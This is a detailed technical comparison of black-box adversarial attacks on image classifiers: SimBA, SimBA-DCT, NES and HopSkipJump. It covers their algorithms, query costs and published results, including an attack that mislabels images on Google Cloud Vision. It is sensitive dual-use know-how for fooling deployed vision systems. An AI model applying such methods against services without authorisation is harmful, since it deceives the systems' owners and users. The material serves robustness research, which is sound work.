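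The idea of searching only the low frequencies comes from Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They reasoned that most of what identifies an object lies in the low frequencies, so a classifier probably responds most strongly to them. To test this, they added random noise of equal strength to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its label. Noise confined to about the lowest eighth of the frequencies on each axis changed the label most often, and noise spread over all frequencies changed it least often. That band contains 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 directions, or 1/64 of the total.

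SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each image axis and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried every direction in the band. The more of the gradient lies in this band, the more the restriction helps. If the band held only its proportional share of the gradient's squared length, 1/64, the slopes along its directions would be no steeper than those along single pixels. If it held a tenth, they would typically be about 2.5 times as steep (√6.4).

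Guo and colleagues compared cosine and pixel directions on an ImageNet image with ResNet-50. They found that 98% of the sampled cosine directions lowered the correct label's score when either added to or subtracted from the image, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The average fall was also steeper in the cosine basis.

Guo and colleagues, who introduced SimBA, suggested looking for still better bases. Lord and colleagues built one by collecting adversarial perturbations from a sample of images and extracting the patterns that best reproduced them. They then used those patterns as SimBA's directions, in order of importance. This basis easily outperformed single pixels but did no better than cosine patterns with a well-chosen number of frequencies. They conclude that the cosine basis is already about as good as any single fixed basis can be.

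### How many queries a direction takes

A direction takes one query if adding the step works and two if it doesn't. Assume the helpful sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the cosine basis, 98% of directions have a helpful sign, so adding works for 49% of them, and the average is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51 queries per direction. In the pixel basis, adding works for 36.5% of directions, and the average is 1.64.

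Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the dataset and classifier. Under the coin-toss assumption, the average can't fall below 1.5, even if every direction helps. An average of 1.4 means that adding the step worked 60% of the time. One likely reason is that both signs can lower the score in some directions, for instance when the classifier's confidence is near a peak. Such a direction always takes one query. The 98% and 73% come from a single image, so they may not be typical.

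### The query counts on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For the targeted attack, they raised the limit to 30,000 directions per image, which allows at most 60,000 queries.

| Attack | Basis | Median queries | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixel (SimBA) | 944 | 1,665 | 98.6% |
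| Untargeted | Cosine (SimBA-DCT) | 582 | 1,283 | 97.8% |
| Targeted | Pixel (SimBA) | 7,038 | 7,899 | 100% |
| Targeted | Cosine (SimBA-DCT) | 4,854 | 8,824 | 96.5% |

In the targeted attack, the cosine basis has a lower median query count than single pixels but a higher mean, because it is faster on most images and much slower on a minority. An attacker with one image to alter would probably start with the cosine basis, but altering a thousand images would take fewer queries in total with single pixels. The success rate of 96.5% implies that 3.5% of the targeted attacks failed, although the paper's text gives a figure of about 2.5% after 60,000 queries.

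Cosine directions seem to fail more often during an attack than the 98% success rate implies. SimBA-DCT's untargeted attacks ended at an average L2 distance of 3.06, which corresponds to (3.06/0.2)² = 234 kept steps. If 98% of directions helped, the median attack of 582 queries would have kept about 378 steps and ended at a distance of 3.9. The comparison is rough because it uses an average distance and a median query count, but the gap is large.

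The cosine basis gives no advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks took a median of 297 queries with single pixels and 312 with cosine patterns, and both succeeded every time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the images having fewer values, which leaves less to gain from narrowing the search.

### Why the faster basis fails more often

According to Guo and colleagues, some images may have no adversarial perturbation made up only of low frequencies. They cite 2018 experiments in which Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted a strong white-box attack to increasingly narrow frequency bands. With the lowest 1/16 of the frequencies on each axis, the success rate fell from 100% to 95.5%, and with the lowest 1/32 it fell to 56%.

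However, the white-box attack still succeeded on every image when limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies, where SimBA-DCT starts. It needed a larger perturbation, with about 2.5 times the mean squared error. That attack seems to have been untargeted, so some images may have no targeted perturbation in that band. But SimBA-DCT widens its band as it runs, and many of its failures seem likely to come from how it searches.

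SimBA uses each direction once and moves at most 0.2 along it, so it can't concentrate a large change in the few patterns that matter most for a particular image, as a white-box attacker can. Using all 2,352 starting directions gives a distance of at most 0.2 × √2,352 = 9.7. The attacker must then move to higher frequencies, where the slopes are usually shallower. If each extension adds seven frequencies per axis, 30,000 directions reach only the lowest 105 of the 224. SimBA-DCT will fail on an image that needs changes in finer detail than that, while the pixel basis can produce detail of any size from the start.

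*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) describes the same tradeoff in a gradient-based attack. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies makes them easier to find in a short search, but it only hinders the attack when the unrestricted version already succeeds consistently.

### Why Inception v3 was harder

Guo and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack on two other classifiers. On DenseNet-121, almost every attack had succeeded after 6,000 queries with single pixels and 4,000 with cosine patterns. On Inception v3, some images took more than 10,000 queries, and they don't explain why.

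Inception v3's higher query count is partly due to image size. Its images have 1.78 times as many values as ResNet-50's, so each pixel direction accounts for a smaller share of the gradient. In the linear calculation above, the number of steps grows with √d, so the larger images would add about a third to the query count.

The actual difference seems to be larger. Lord and colleagues scaled their distance limit to the size of the image, and their surrogate-guided SimBA still took about three times as many queries on Inception v3 as on ResNet-50. But their surrogate was another ResNet, which probably made its directions a better match for ResNet-50. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) ran the original SimBA-DCT code without a surrogate, with at most 2,000 queries and an L2 limit of 5. The attack succeeded on 87.0% of images against ResNet-50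 and 61.2% against Inception v3. However, they used the same limit for both classifiers, so the typical change allowed per value was about a quarter smaller on Inception v3.

Li and colleagues also ran a white-box attack restricted to low frequencies on 100 images. It fooled both classifiers every time, with an average L2 distance of 2.06 on ResNet-50 and 1.86 on Inception v3. Small low-frequency perturbations therefore exist for Inception v3 too, but they are probably hard to find without the gradient. None of these experiments isolates the cause, which could also be how the network was designed or trained.

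### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues used SimBA to attack Google Cloud Vision on 50 randomly chosen images, trying to remove each image's three top labels. It had succeeded on about 70% of them after 5,000 calls per image, which would cost $7.50 per image at Google's price. In one example, the attack caused a picture of camera equipment to be labelled "Weapon" and "Gun", both at 94%.

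For comparison, "Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" also tested the low-frequency boundary attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, a decision-based attack that approaches the original image in small random steps, using low-frequency noise. It succeeded on about 25% of images after the same number of calls. An attack counted as successful once its L2 distance from the original image was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA attack.

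With only 50 images, the 70% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is small beside a gap of 45 points. But SimBA has an advantage in this comparison, because it uses the scores that the service returns, while the boundary attack uses only the top label. The result shows that SimBA works on a commercial service with an incomplete list of scores, but not how much of its lead comes from this extra information rather than its search method.

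Li and colleagues later tried to achieve the same goal on the same service, also with 50 images. Their attack also searches low-frequency patterns, but it uses its earlier results to choose the next step. It succeeded on 84% of the images, with an average of 314 queries per success. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues limited the L∞ distance to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale instead of limiting L2, and Google may have changed its classifier in the meantime.

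## How does HopSkipJump work from labels alone?

SimBA relies on scores to show which small steps help. Labels can't show this near the original photograph, so HopSkipJump starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however distorted it looks, and moves it towards the original. A query on an image x′ reveals only the sign of the margin:

φ(x′) = +1 if x′ has a label that the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't

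In an untargeted attack, the attacker mixes the original image with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class, since noise would rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000. Chen and colleagues swap these two starting images in their description of the algorithm but state them correctly in their account of the experiments.

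### The Boundary Attack and its rejected steps

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already shown that an attack can work backwards from a wrong label. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk along the decision boundary. At each step the attacker:

1. moves the image a short way in a random direction, chosen so that its distance from the original stays the same;
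2. moves it slightly towards the original;
3. keeps the result if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back.

The attacker adjusts the length of both moves during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways move, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the boundary curves too sharply, so the attacker shortens the sideways move. The attacker also shortens the move towards the original if it fails too often, and the attack ends when the length of that move is close to zero.

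The Boundary Attack finds very small perturbations. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per value, or an L2 distance of about 0.12. Two white-box attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, reached about 0.11 and 0.18 respectively. The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see.

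The Boundary Attack is slow partly because it wastes information. A rejected step uses as many queries as a successful one, and it shows that the boundary lies in that direction, so a step the opposite way would probably keep the wrong label. The Boundary Attack ignores this and draws a new direction at random. Chen and colleagues instead test a batch of random directions and use all the resulting labels, including those from steps that lose the wrong label, to estimate which way the boundary faces. The attacker can also save time by submitting the whole batch at once, whereas each step of the Boundary Attack has to wait for the previous one.

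### One iteration in three stages

Let x* be the original image and x̃ the current image, which the classifier mislabels. Iteration t of the L2 version has three stages.

**Boundary search.** The attacker looks for the boundary on the straight line between the two images:

x(w) = (1 − w) x* + w x̃

Here w is the share of the current perturbation that remains, so w = 0 gives the original and w = 1 gives the current image. The attacker queries the midpoint of this range, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats until the range is no wider than a threshold θ. The end with the wrong label becomes the boundary image xₜ.

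**Gradient direction.** The attacker draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and queries the probes xₜ + δu_b, where δ is a very small distance. Each probe returns a label φ_b of +1 or −1, and φ̄ is their average. The estimate is

g = 1/(B − 1) × Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

The estimate g adds the directions that keep the wrong label and subtracts the others, so it points away from the boundary into the region of wrong labels.

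**Step.** The attacker moves the image along the estimate:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + ξ g/‖g‖, starting with ξ = ‖xₜ − x*‖/√t

If the classifier labels this image correctly, the attacker halves ξ and tries again until the label is wrong. The next iteration starts from the resulting image.

The step usually takes the image further from the original. Its purpose is to move away from the boundary, so that the next search can go back towards the original along a better line. Take an image with two values, both 0.20 in the original, and suppose that the classifier gives a wrong label whenever the second value is above 0.30. The attack starts from (0.80, 0.40), and the estimated direction is exactly right each time:

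| Stage | Image | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.63 |
| First search | (0.50, 0.30) | 0.32 |
| First step | (0.50, 0.62) | 0.51 |
| Second search | (0.27, 0.30) | 0.12 |
| Second step | (0.27, 0.39) | 0.20 |
| Third search | (0.24, 0.30) | 0.11 |

The nearest boundary image is (0.20, 0.30), at a distance of 0.10, so two steps and three searches have almost reached it.

Subtracting φ̄, the average label, matters when the labels are uneven. Suppose 70 of 100 probes return +1 and 30 return −1 because xₜ lies slightly inside the wrong-label region. The average is 0.4, so the weights become +0.6 and −1.4, and the two groups' weights total +42 and −42. Without the subtraction, the surplus of positive labels would add random directions unrelated to the boundary to the estimate. Here the subtraction reduces the squared length of the noise by about 16%.

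### The L∞ version

To minimise the L∞ distance, the attacker changes two of the stages. The step uses the signs of the estimate, as in the NES attack, so every value moves by the full ξ. The boundary search clips the perturbation instead of shrinking all of it in proportion. If c is w times the current L∞ distance, the clipped value at position i is

max{ min{x̃ᵢ, x*ᵢ + c}, x*ᵢ − c }

This is the same clip as in the NES attack, with c as the limit. The formula printed by Chen and colleagues misplaces some symbols. Its inner part is the smaller of x*ᵢ and x*ᵢ + c, which is always x*ᵢ, so it can't perform the clip they describe.

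Suppose one value has moved by 0.30 and another by 0.05. Halving the L∞ distance by clipping leaves changes of 0.15 and 0.05, while the straight-line search would leave 0.15 and 0.025. Clipping therefore keeps more of the perturbation at the same L∞ distance. The attacker also uses L∞ distances to set ξ and δ.

### Why the probes must be close to the boundary

The probes, which are all close to xₜ, are informative only if they fall on both sides of the boundary. Well inside the wrong-label region, every probe returns +1, so the average is also +1 and subtracting it gives an estimate of zero.

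In a high-dimensional image this is a demanding condition, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. A probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues set

δ = D/d and, for the L2 version, θ = 1/d^(3/2)

where D is the distance from the original before the search. The search can then leave a gap of at most θD = D/d^(3/2) between xₜ and the boundary, which is exactly δ/√d.

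Even with the largest possible gap, about 16% of the probes would cross a flat boundary. If the gap were five times as wide, fewer than one in a million would. The attack also needs reliable labels, because, as *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) points out, one wrong label during the search can leave the image far from the boundary.

Longer probes would work with a wider gap, but because the boundary curves, their results would reflect its curvature as well as its direction. Chen and colleagues tested probes from a hundredth to a hundred times their proposed length on CIFAR-10, comparing the estimated gradients with the true gradient. The proposed length gave the highest average cosine similarity. Subtracting φ̄ also improved the estimates, especially at badly chosen lengths.

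The probes may be too short to work against a real service. At an L2 distance of 9.75 on an ImageNet image, the probe length δ is about 0.000065, which changes a typical pixel value by about 1/23,000 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. A service that accepts only whole steps would round away nearly all of this change, so an attacker would need much longer probes.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove three results, each about a different part of the method.

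Theorem 1 describes the attack's path when the attacker knows the true gradient. It assumes a classifier with two labels, a margin whose gradient changes smoothly, and a gradient that never gets close to zero on the boundary. The step has length ‖xₜ − x*‖/t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1. Then the line from the original to the boundary image gradually becomes perpendicular to the boundary. The cosine between this line and the gradient differs from 1 by at most a constant times t^(q−1).

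The nearest boundary image has this property, but more distant ones can too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. It also doesn't quite cover the algorithm, whose step of ‖xₜ − x*‖/√t corresponds to q = ½, just outside the permitted range. In a test on CIFAR-10, this step size still reduced the distance faster than constant steps or steps that shrank at other rates. Searching over many lengths for each step eventually worked about as well, but used extra queries at the start.

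By Theorem 2, if xₜ lies exactly on the boundary and the gradient changes smoothly, the average of many estimates points along the true gradient as δ approaches zero. The error bound grows with (δd)², so Chen and colleagues make δ proportional to 1/d. The theorem applies only to the average, so a single estimate from 100 probes can still be very poor.

Subtracting φ̄ reduces the variance of the estimate when the labels are uneven enough (Theorem 3). With 100 probes, the threshold is a split of roughly 55 to 45.

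The attack can also work when these assumptions fail. Chen and colleagues ran it on a model with no gradient, a random forest that classified MNIST handwritten digits after converting every pixel to black or white. With the more robust of two settings for that conversion, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. So the method needs only a boundary with a rough overall direction, even though it is built around a gradient.

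### How many queries an iteration takes

The binary search halves its range until it is no wider than θ, using one query per halving. For an ImageNet image with d = 150,528, θ = 1/d^(3/2) is about 1/58 million, so the search takes 26 queries. In the L∞ version, θ is 1/d² and the search takes 35 queries.

The number of probes increases during the attack. Chen and colleagues use 100√t in iteration t, so the first iteration has 100 probes and the fourth has 200. The step takes at least one more query. The L2 version therefore costs about

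27 + 100√t queries in iteration t

The first five iterations add up to 972 queries, and the search that completes the last one brings the total to 998. Finding a starting image adds a few more. The same formula gives these approximate totals for larger budgets:

| Query budget | Iterations | Share spent on boundary searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 9% |
| 20,000 | 42 | 6% |

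HopSkipJump therefore uses most of its queries to estimate the direction of the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of HopSkipJump and similar attacks, and contrasts them with methods that avoid this estimate.

### What a label is worth

A label contains much less information than a score, so one might expect the estimate to be much worse than that of the NES attack. The following calculation, which is not from the HopSkipJump paper, suggests otherwise. Assume that the boundary is flat near xₜ and that xₜ lies exactly on it. Only the directions of the probes matter, so treat each u_b as a list of d standard normal draws, and let a_b be its part along the gradient. The label is then the sign of a_b, and leaving out the subtraction, the estimate is the average of sign(a_b) u_b. It has two parts:

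- Along the gradient, its length is the average of |a_b|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80.
- In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is an average of B random draws, with a typical size of 1/√B. Together they have a length of about √((d − 1)/B).

When B is much smaller than d, the cosine with the true gradient is therefore

cosine ≈ √(2/π) / √(d/B) = √(2B/(πd))

For 100 probes on an ImageNet image, this gives 0.021. The √(k/d) formula for the NES attack gives 0.018 for 100 queries used as 50 pairs, so the label-based estimate is about 13% better.

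Two published results support the figure. The general formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reduces to the same expression when the labels have no noise and the image is exactly on the boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), whose *QEBA* attack is based on HopSkipJump, derive an expected cosine proportional to √(B/d) for orthogonal probes. They estimate it at "only around 0.02" for the same image size and 100 probes.

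Labels work this well because the attacker knows that the margin at xₜ is close to zero, so one query per direction shows whether the margin rises or falls. The NES attack uses two queries per direction to cancel the starting score. If an attacker with scores also knew the starting value and used one query per direction, the cosine would be √(B/d), or 0.026. Keeping only the sign of each slope lowers the cosine by about a fifth, which would take about 57% more queries to make up.

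Near the boundary, then, a label is about as useful as a score, so the extra queries that a label-only attack needs must have another cause. The boundary searches account for only a small share of them, and the starting point is a more likely cause. The NES attack begins at the original image and stays close to it, where the gradient changes slowly from one step to the next. HopSkipJump makes its first estimates on a distant part of the boundary, and these may be of little use closer to the original.

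The label-only version of the NES attack doesn't keep the image on the decision boundary, so it can't use a single label in place of a score. It therefore needs 2,500 queries for one gradient estimate, while HopSkipJump's first estimate takes 126, including the search for the boundary.

### Why the distance falls slowly

The same flat-boundary model shows how such poor directions still bring the image closer. Let h be the distance from the original to the boundary, D the current distance of the image, and c the cosine of the estimate. A step of length ξ moves the image cξ away from the boundary. The rest of the step is nearly all noise at right angles to the perturbation, and it lengthens the perturbation to about √(D² + ξ²). The next search then shrinks the whole perturbation by a factor of h/(h + cξ). When D is much larger than h, the new distance is

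D_new ≈ √(D² + ξ²) × h/(h + cξ)

The best step length is ξ = cD²/h, which gives

1/D_new² ≈ 1/D² + c²/h²

Each iteration therefore adds c²/h² = 2B/(πdh²) to 1/D². After a total of N probes, if the starting image was far away, the distance is about

D ≈ h √(πd/(2N))

Halving the distance takes four times as many probes. The model also supports the step size that Chen and colleagues use, D/√t, which Theorem 1 just fails to cover. Substituting the model's distance into the best step length gives ξ = D√(B/N). With B = 100√t probes per iteration, the total N is about 67 t^(3/2), so the best step is about 1.2 D/√t, close to theirs.

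In the ImageNet experiment, the distance fell faster than the model predicts. Using five times as many queries reduced the median distance for untargeted attacks from 9.75 to 2.30, a factor of 4.2 instead of the predicted 2.2. Another fourfold increase reduced it by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2. This is probably because real boundaries curve, so the attack can move to parts of the boundary closer to the original, and h gets smaller.

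### The original results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with 100 ImageNet images, ten from each of ten randomly chosen classes. They compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt Attack, an earlier label-only method that looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. In the targeted tests, every attack used the same target label and starting photograph for a given image. The table gives median distances from the original images.

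| Distance and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| L2, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt Attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| L∞, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
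| | Opt Attack | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| L∞, targeted | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| | Opt Attack | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump got closer to the original image in L2 distance with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. The L∞ comparison is less fair because the Boundary Attack was designed only to reduce L2 distance.

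HopSkipJump's lead over the Boundary Attack depends on the query budget and the goal. In the untargeted L2 attack, the Boundary Attack's distance was about four times as large as HopSkipJump's after 1,000 queries, 14 times as large after 5,000 and three times as large after 20,000. In the targeted L2 attack, this ratio kept growing, from 1.2 after 1,000 queries to 3.7 after 20,000. On MNIST, the two untargeted attacks reached almost the same distance after 20,000 queries, 1.48 and 1.50. HopSkipJump had stopped improving there, but on ImageNet it was still improving after 25,000.

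Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. A median L2 distance of 10.95 corresponds to a typical change of about seven steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about half a step for the untargeted attack with the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues report that targeted white-box attacks reached an L2 distance of 0.96 and an L∞ distance of 0.01. Untargeted HopSkipJump, which has an easier task, matched these distances with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the targeted version did not match them within 25,000. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version came close to white-box results with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

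Part of the difficulty may come from the starting photograph. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can lead the attack to a poor local minimum, where no small move along the boundary brings the image closer to the original, though a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Brendel and colleagues had earlier run the Boundary Attack ten times on one image to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at two different solutions, at similar distances from the original. Because that attack was untargeted and the test used a single image, it is weak evidence about targeted attacks that start from photographs.

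More recent measurements give much larger distances. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports HopSkipJump's results for 1,000 ImageNet images on the classifier Inception-v4. The mean untargeted L2 distance was 44.53 after 2,000 queries and 11.65 after 10,000, and the mean targeted distance was 19.52 after 20,000. These figures are means rather than medians and come from a different classifier, so they don't contradict the 2019 figures, but they suggest that a median of 0.84 is a poor guide to the hardest images. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* gives the same mean of 44.53 after 2,000 queries, so the two papers probably report the same run and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

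## Which of the three needs the fewest queries?

In the published results, SimBA needs the fewest queries of the three attacks, provided that the attacker can see the classifier's scores. The NES attack probably needs two or three times as many, although the paper that introduced SimBA reports seventeen times as many for untargeted attacks. HopSkipJump needs roughly two to four times as many queries as SimBA to bring an image equally close to the original, which is a small increase for an attack that works without scores. The comparison between SimBA and NES is more reliable because both attacks were run against the same classifier, whereas most of the numbers for HopSkipJump come from separate papers.

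### SimBA and NES on the same classifier

Guo and colleagues ran the NES attack, which they call "QL-attack", and both versions of SimBA against a pretrained ResNet-50:

| Goal | Attack | Average queries until success | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | NES attack | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| | SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| | SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
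| Targeted | NES attack | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| | SimBA | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| | SimBA-DCT | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

Success rates are directly comparable only when the attackers have the same limits and information and target the same classifier with similar images. When these conditions differ, one attack is still better if it succeeds more often at a harder task, with fewer queries, smaller changes and less information. If it does better on some of these measures and worse on others, the answer depends on which ones matter most to the attacker.

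Given the same access to the classifier's scores, SimBA with single pixels beats NES on all three measures in both untargeted and targeted attacks. SimBA-DCT beats NES on all three only in untargeted attacks, because its targeted success rate is 2.2 percentage points lower. NES took 17 times as many queries as pixel SimBA in untargeted attacks, but only 2.6 times as many in targeted ones.

NES needed fewer queries for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones and failed on far fewer images, which is odd because targeted attacks are harder. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so an attacker could have run the targeted attack on every image and fooled the classifier on at least 98.7% of them, with an average of no more than 20,614 queries on those images. That would beat the untargeted result in the table, so the 28,174 queries can't be the best that NES can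 do. Guo and colleagues don't comment on this.

The settings are one possible cause. Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings, which Ilyas and colleagues had used for targeted attacks on Inception v3 within an L∞ limit. They also used a single step size, 0.2, for both targeted and untargeted SimBA attacks, but they had chosen that value themselves. They state the maximum number of directions SimBA could try but give no query limit for NES, so it is unclear how many queries NES made on the 14.6% of images where it failed.

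The L2 column is also an unfair test of NES. At the default setting, a single signed NES step moves a ResNet-50 input image up to 3.9 in L2 distance, almost as far as SimBA moves it in a whole attack.

### How large the lead really is

NES appears much more efficient in independent runs. In the two untargeted runs described earlier, on Inception v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries, NES averaged about 1,700 queries per success, almost the same as SimBA. But it failed on about a fifth of the images, and these averages exclude failures.

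A few difficult images could account for much of the gap between these averages and 28,174. In the second run, NES fooled Inception v3 on 80.3% of images with an average of 1,660 queries. If it did the same on ResNet-50 for the first 80.3% of images, the additional images that brought its success rate to 85.4% and its average to 28,174 would have needed an average of about 450,000 queries each. That is possible if the limit was a million queries, as in the original NES experiment.

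The hardest images can't be the whole explanation, because NES was also slower on ordinary ones in Guo and colleagues' experiment. They plotted the success rate against the number of queries, and SimBA's rose much faster for both goals. They also compared the attacks on several randomly chosen images, and SimBA needed fewer queries on almost all of them. SimBA-DCT needed only 36 queries on one image.

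A fairer measure charges each attack for its failures:

cost per success = average queries per success + (failures ÷ successes) × queries spent on each failure

For the second independent run of NES, this gives 1,660 + (19.7/80.3) × 10,000, or about 4,100 queries. A failed SimBA attack tries 10,000 directions, which takes about 15,000 queries at 1.5 each, so the estimate for SimBA is 1,665 + (1.4/98.6) × 15,000, or about 1,900 queries. By this estimate, NES needs about 2.2 times as many queries as SimBA. The two runs used different classifiers and limits, and Inception v3 is probably the harder target, so the gap could be smaller on a common classifier.

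The targeted rows of the table support a ratio of about this size. They are also more trustworthy, because the NES settings were chosen for targeted attacks. NES averaged 20,614 queries, close to the 24,780 originally reported for Inception v3 in 2017. Pixel SimBA succeeded on every image, so its average of 7,899 needs no correction for failures. For SimBA-DCT, adding about 45,000 queries for each failure raises the average per success from 8,824 to about 10,500 queries, still about half the NES figure.

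SimBA's lead over NES is slightly smaller when measured by median queries. In the original targeted experiments, the NES median was 1.6 times SimBA's with single pixels and 2.4 times SimBA's with cosine patterns, though the NES figure again comes from Inception v3, which takes larger images.

### HopSkipJump beside SimBA

HopSkipJump does not appear in the table above, so a comparison has to combine experiments with different designs:

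| | SimBA | NES attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100, from ten classes |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Attacker sees | All scores | All scores | Predicted label |
| Attack ends | When the label changes | When the target label comes top | When the budget runs out |
| Main figures | Average queries and average L2 distance | Median queries within an L∞ limit | Median distance after a given number of queries |

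The most useful way to compare HopSkipJump with SimBA is by how many queries HopSkipJump takes to reach the distance at which SimBA stops. The estimates below use HopSkipJump's reported median distances and assume that each 1% increase in queries reduced the distance by a constant percentage. This assumption covers the gaps between the reported points and, for the targeted attack, the range beyond the last point at 20,000 queries.

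| Goal | SimBA's directions | L2 distance | SimBA's queries | HopSkipJump's queries (estimated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixels | 3.98 | 1,665 | 2,700 | 1.6 |
| Untargeted | Cosine patterns | 3.06 | 1,283 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| Targeted | Pixels | 9.53 | 7,899 | 23,300 | 2.9 |
| Targeted | Cosine patterns | 7.04 | 8,824 | 32,500 | 3.7 |

These ratios probably make HopSkipJump look better than it is, because they compare its medians with SimBA's averages, and a few difficult images can raise an average considerably. In the 2025 experiment on Inception-v4 described earlier, HopSkipJump's average untargeted distance was still 44.53 after 2,000 queries. The curve used for the table shows a median of about 5.2 on ResNet-50 after the same number of queries. The change of model accounts for part of this more than eightfold difference, but probably not all of it.

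SimBA-DCT and HopSkipJump can be compared at a limit of 2,000 queries and an L2 distance of 5. In the 2020 test by Li and colleagues, SimBA-DCT fooled ResNet-50 on 87.0% of images within those limits. HopSkipJump's median distance after 2,000 queries was about 5.2, so it would have met them on slightly less than half of its images. An attacker limited to few queries therefore gains a lot from seeing scores.

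SimBA's advantage shrinks if the attacker wants a smaller perturbation, which requires a smaller step size from the start. In the linear model described earlier, the number of queries times the square of the distance stays constant when the step size changes. This gives the following estimates for untargeted attacks:

| L2 distance | SimBA, pixels | SimBA-DCT | HopSkipJump (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
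| 2.30 | 5,000 | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 0.84 | 37,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

Under this model, HopSkipJump needs as many queries as pixel SimBA at a distance of 2.30 and only about half as many at 0.84. SimBA-DCT still needs slightly fewer than HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump probably gains on pixel SimBA at smaller distances because it keeps moving to parts of the boundary closer to the original, while SimBA never returns to a direction it has already used. However, the SimBA figures are extrapolated from a single step size, and an experiment with smaller steps could easily give a different crossing point.

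Two older label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, appear in both the SimBA and HopSkipJump papers, which gives a rough check on how far such comparisons can be trusted. For the SimBA paper, Guo and colleagues took their figures for both attacks from earlier publications: an average L2 distance of 5.98 after 123,407 queries for the Boundary Attack, and 6.98 after 71,100 for Opt Attack. For the HopSkipJump paper, Chen and colleagues ran both attacks themselves and found median distances of 2.71 for the Boundary Attack and 5.26 for Opt Attack after 20,000 queries.

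Both sets of figures are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, but in the SimBA paper the Boundary Attack ends more than twice as far from the original image as in the other paper, after six times as many queries. Different images, different stopping rules, and the use of averages in one paper and medians in the other may explain some of this. Differences between experiments can therefore be larger than the estimated gap between SimBA and HopSkipJump. The direction of that gap is still plausible, because SimBA has more information and the gap has the same direction in the 2,000-query comparison.

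### HopSkipJump beside NES

For targeted attacks under an L∞ limit, NES needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. Half of the NES attacks reached the target label within a distance of 0.05 after 11,550 queries. HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.091 after 20,000 queries. If that distance kept falling at its rate between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, it would reach 0.05 after about 51,000 queries, or 4.5 times as many as NES.

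NES loses this lead when the classifier returns less information. With only the top label and its score, NES's median query count was about the same as the estimate for HopSkipJump, and with only the label it was about 50 times that estimate. All three attacks start from an image of the target class, so HopSkipJump appears to make much better use of the label than label-only NES.

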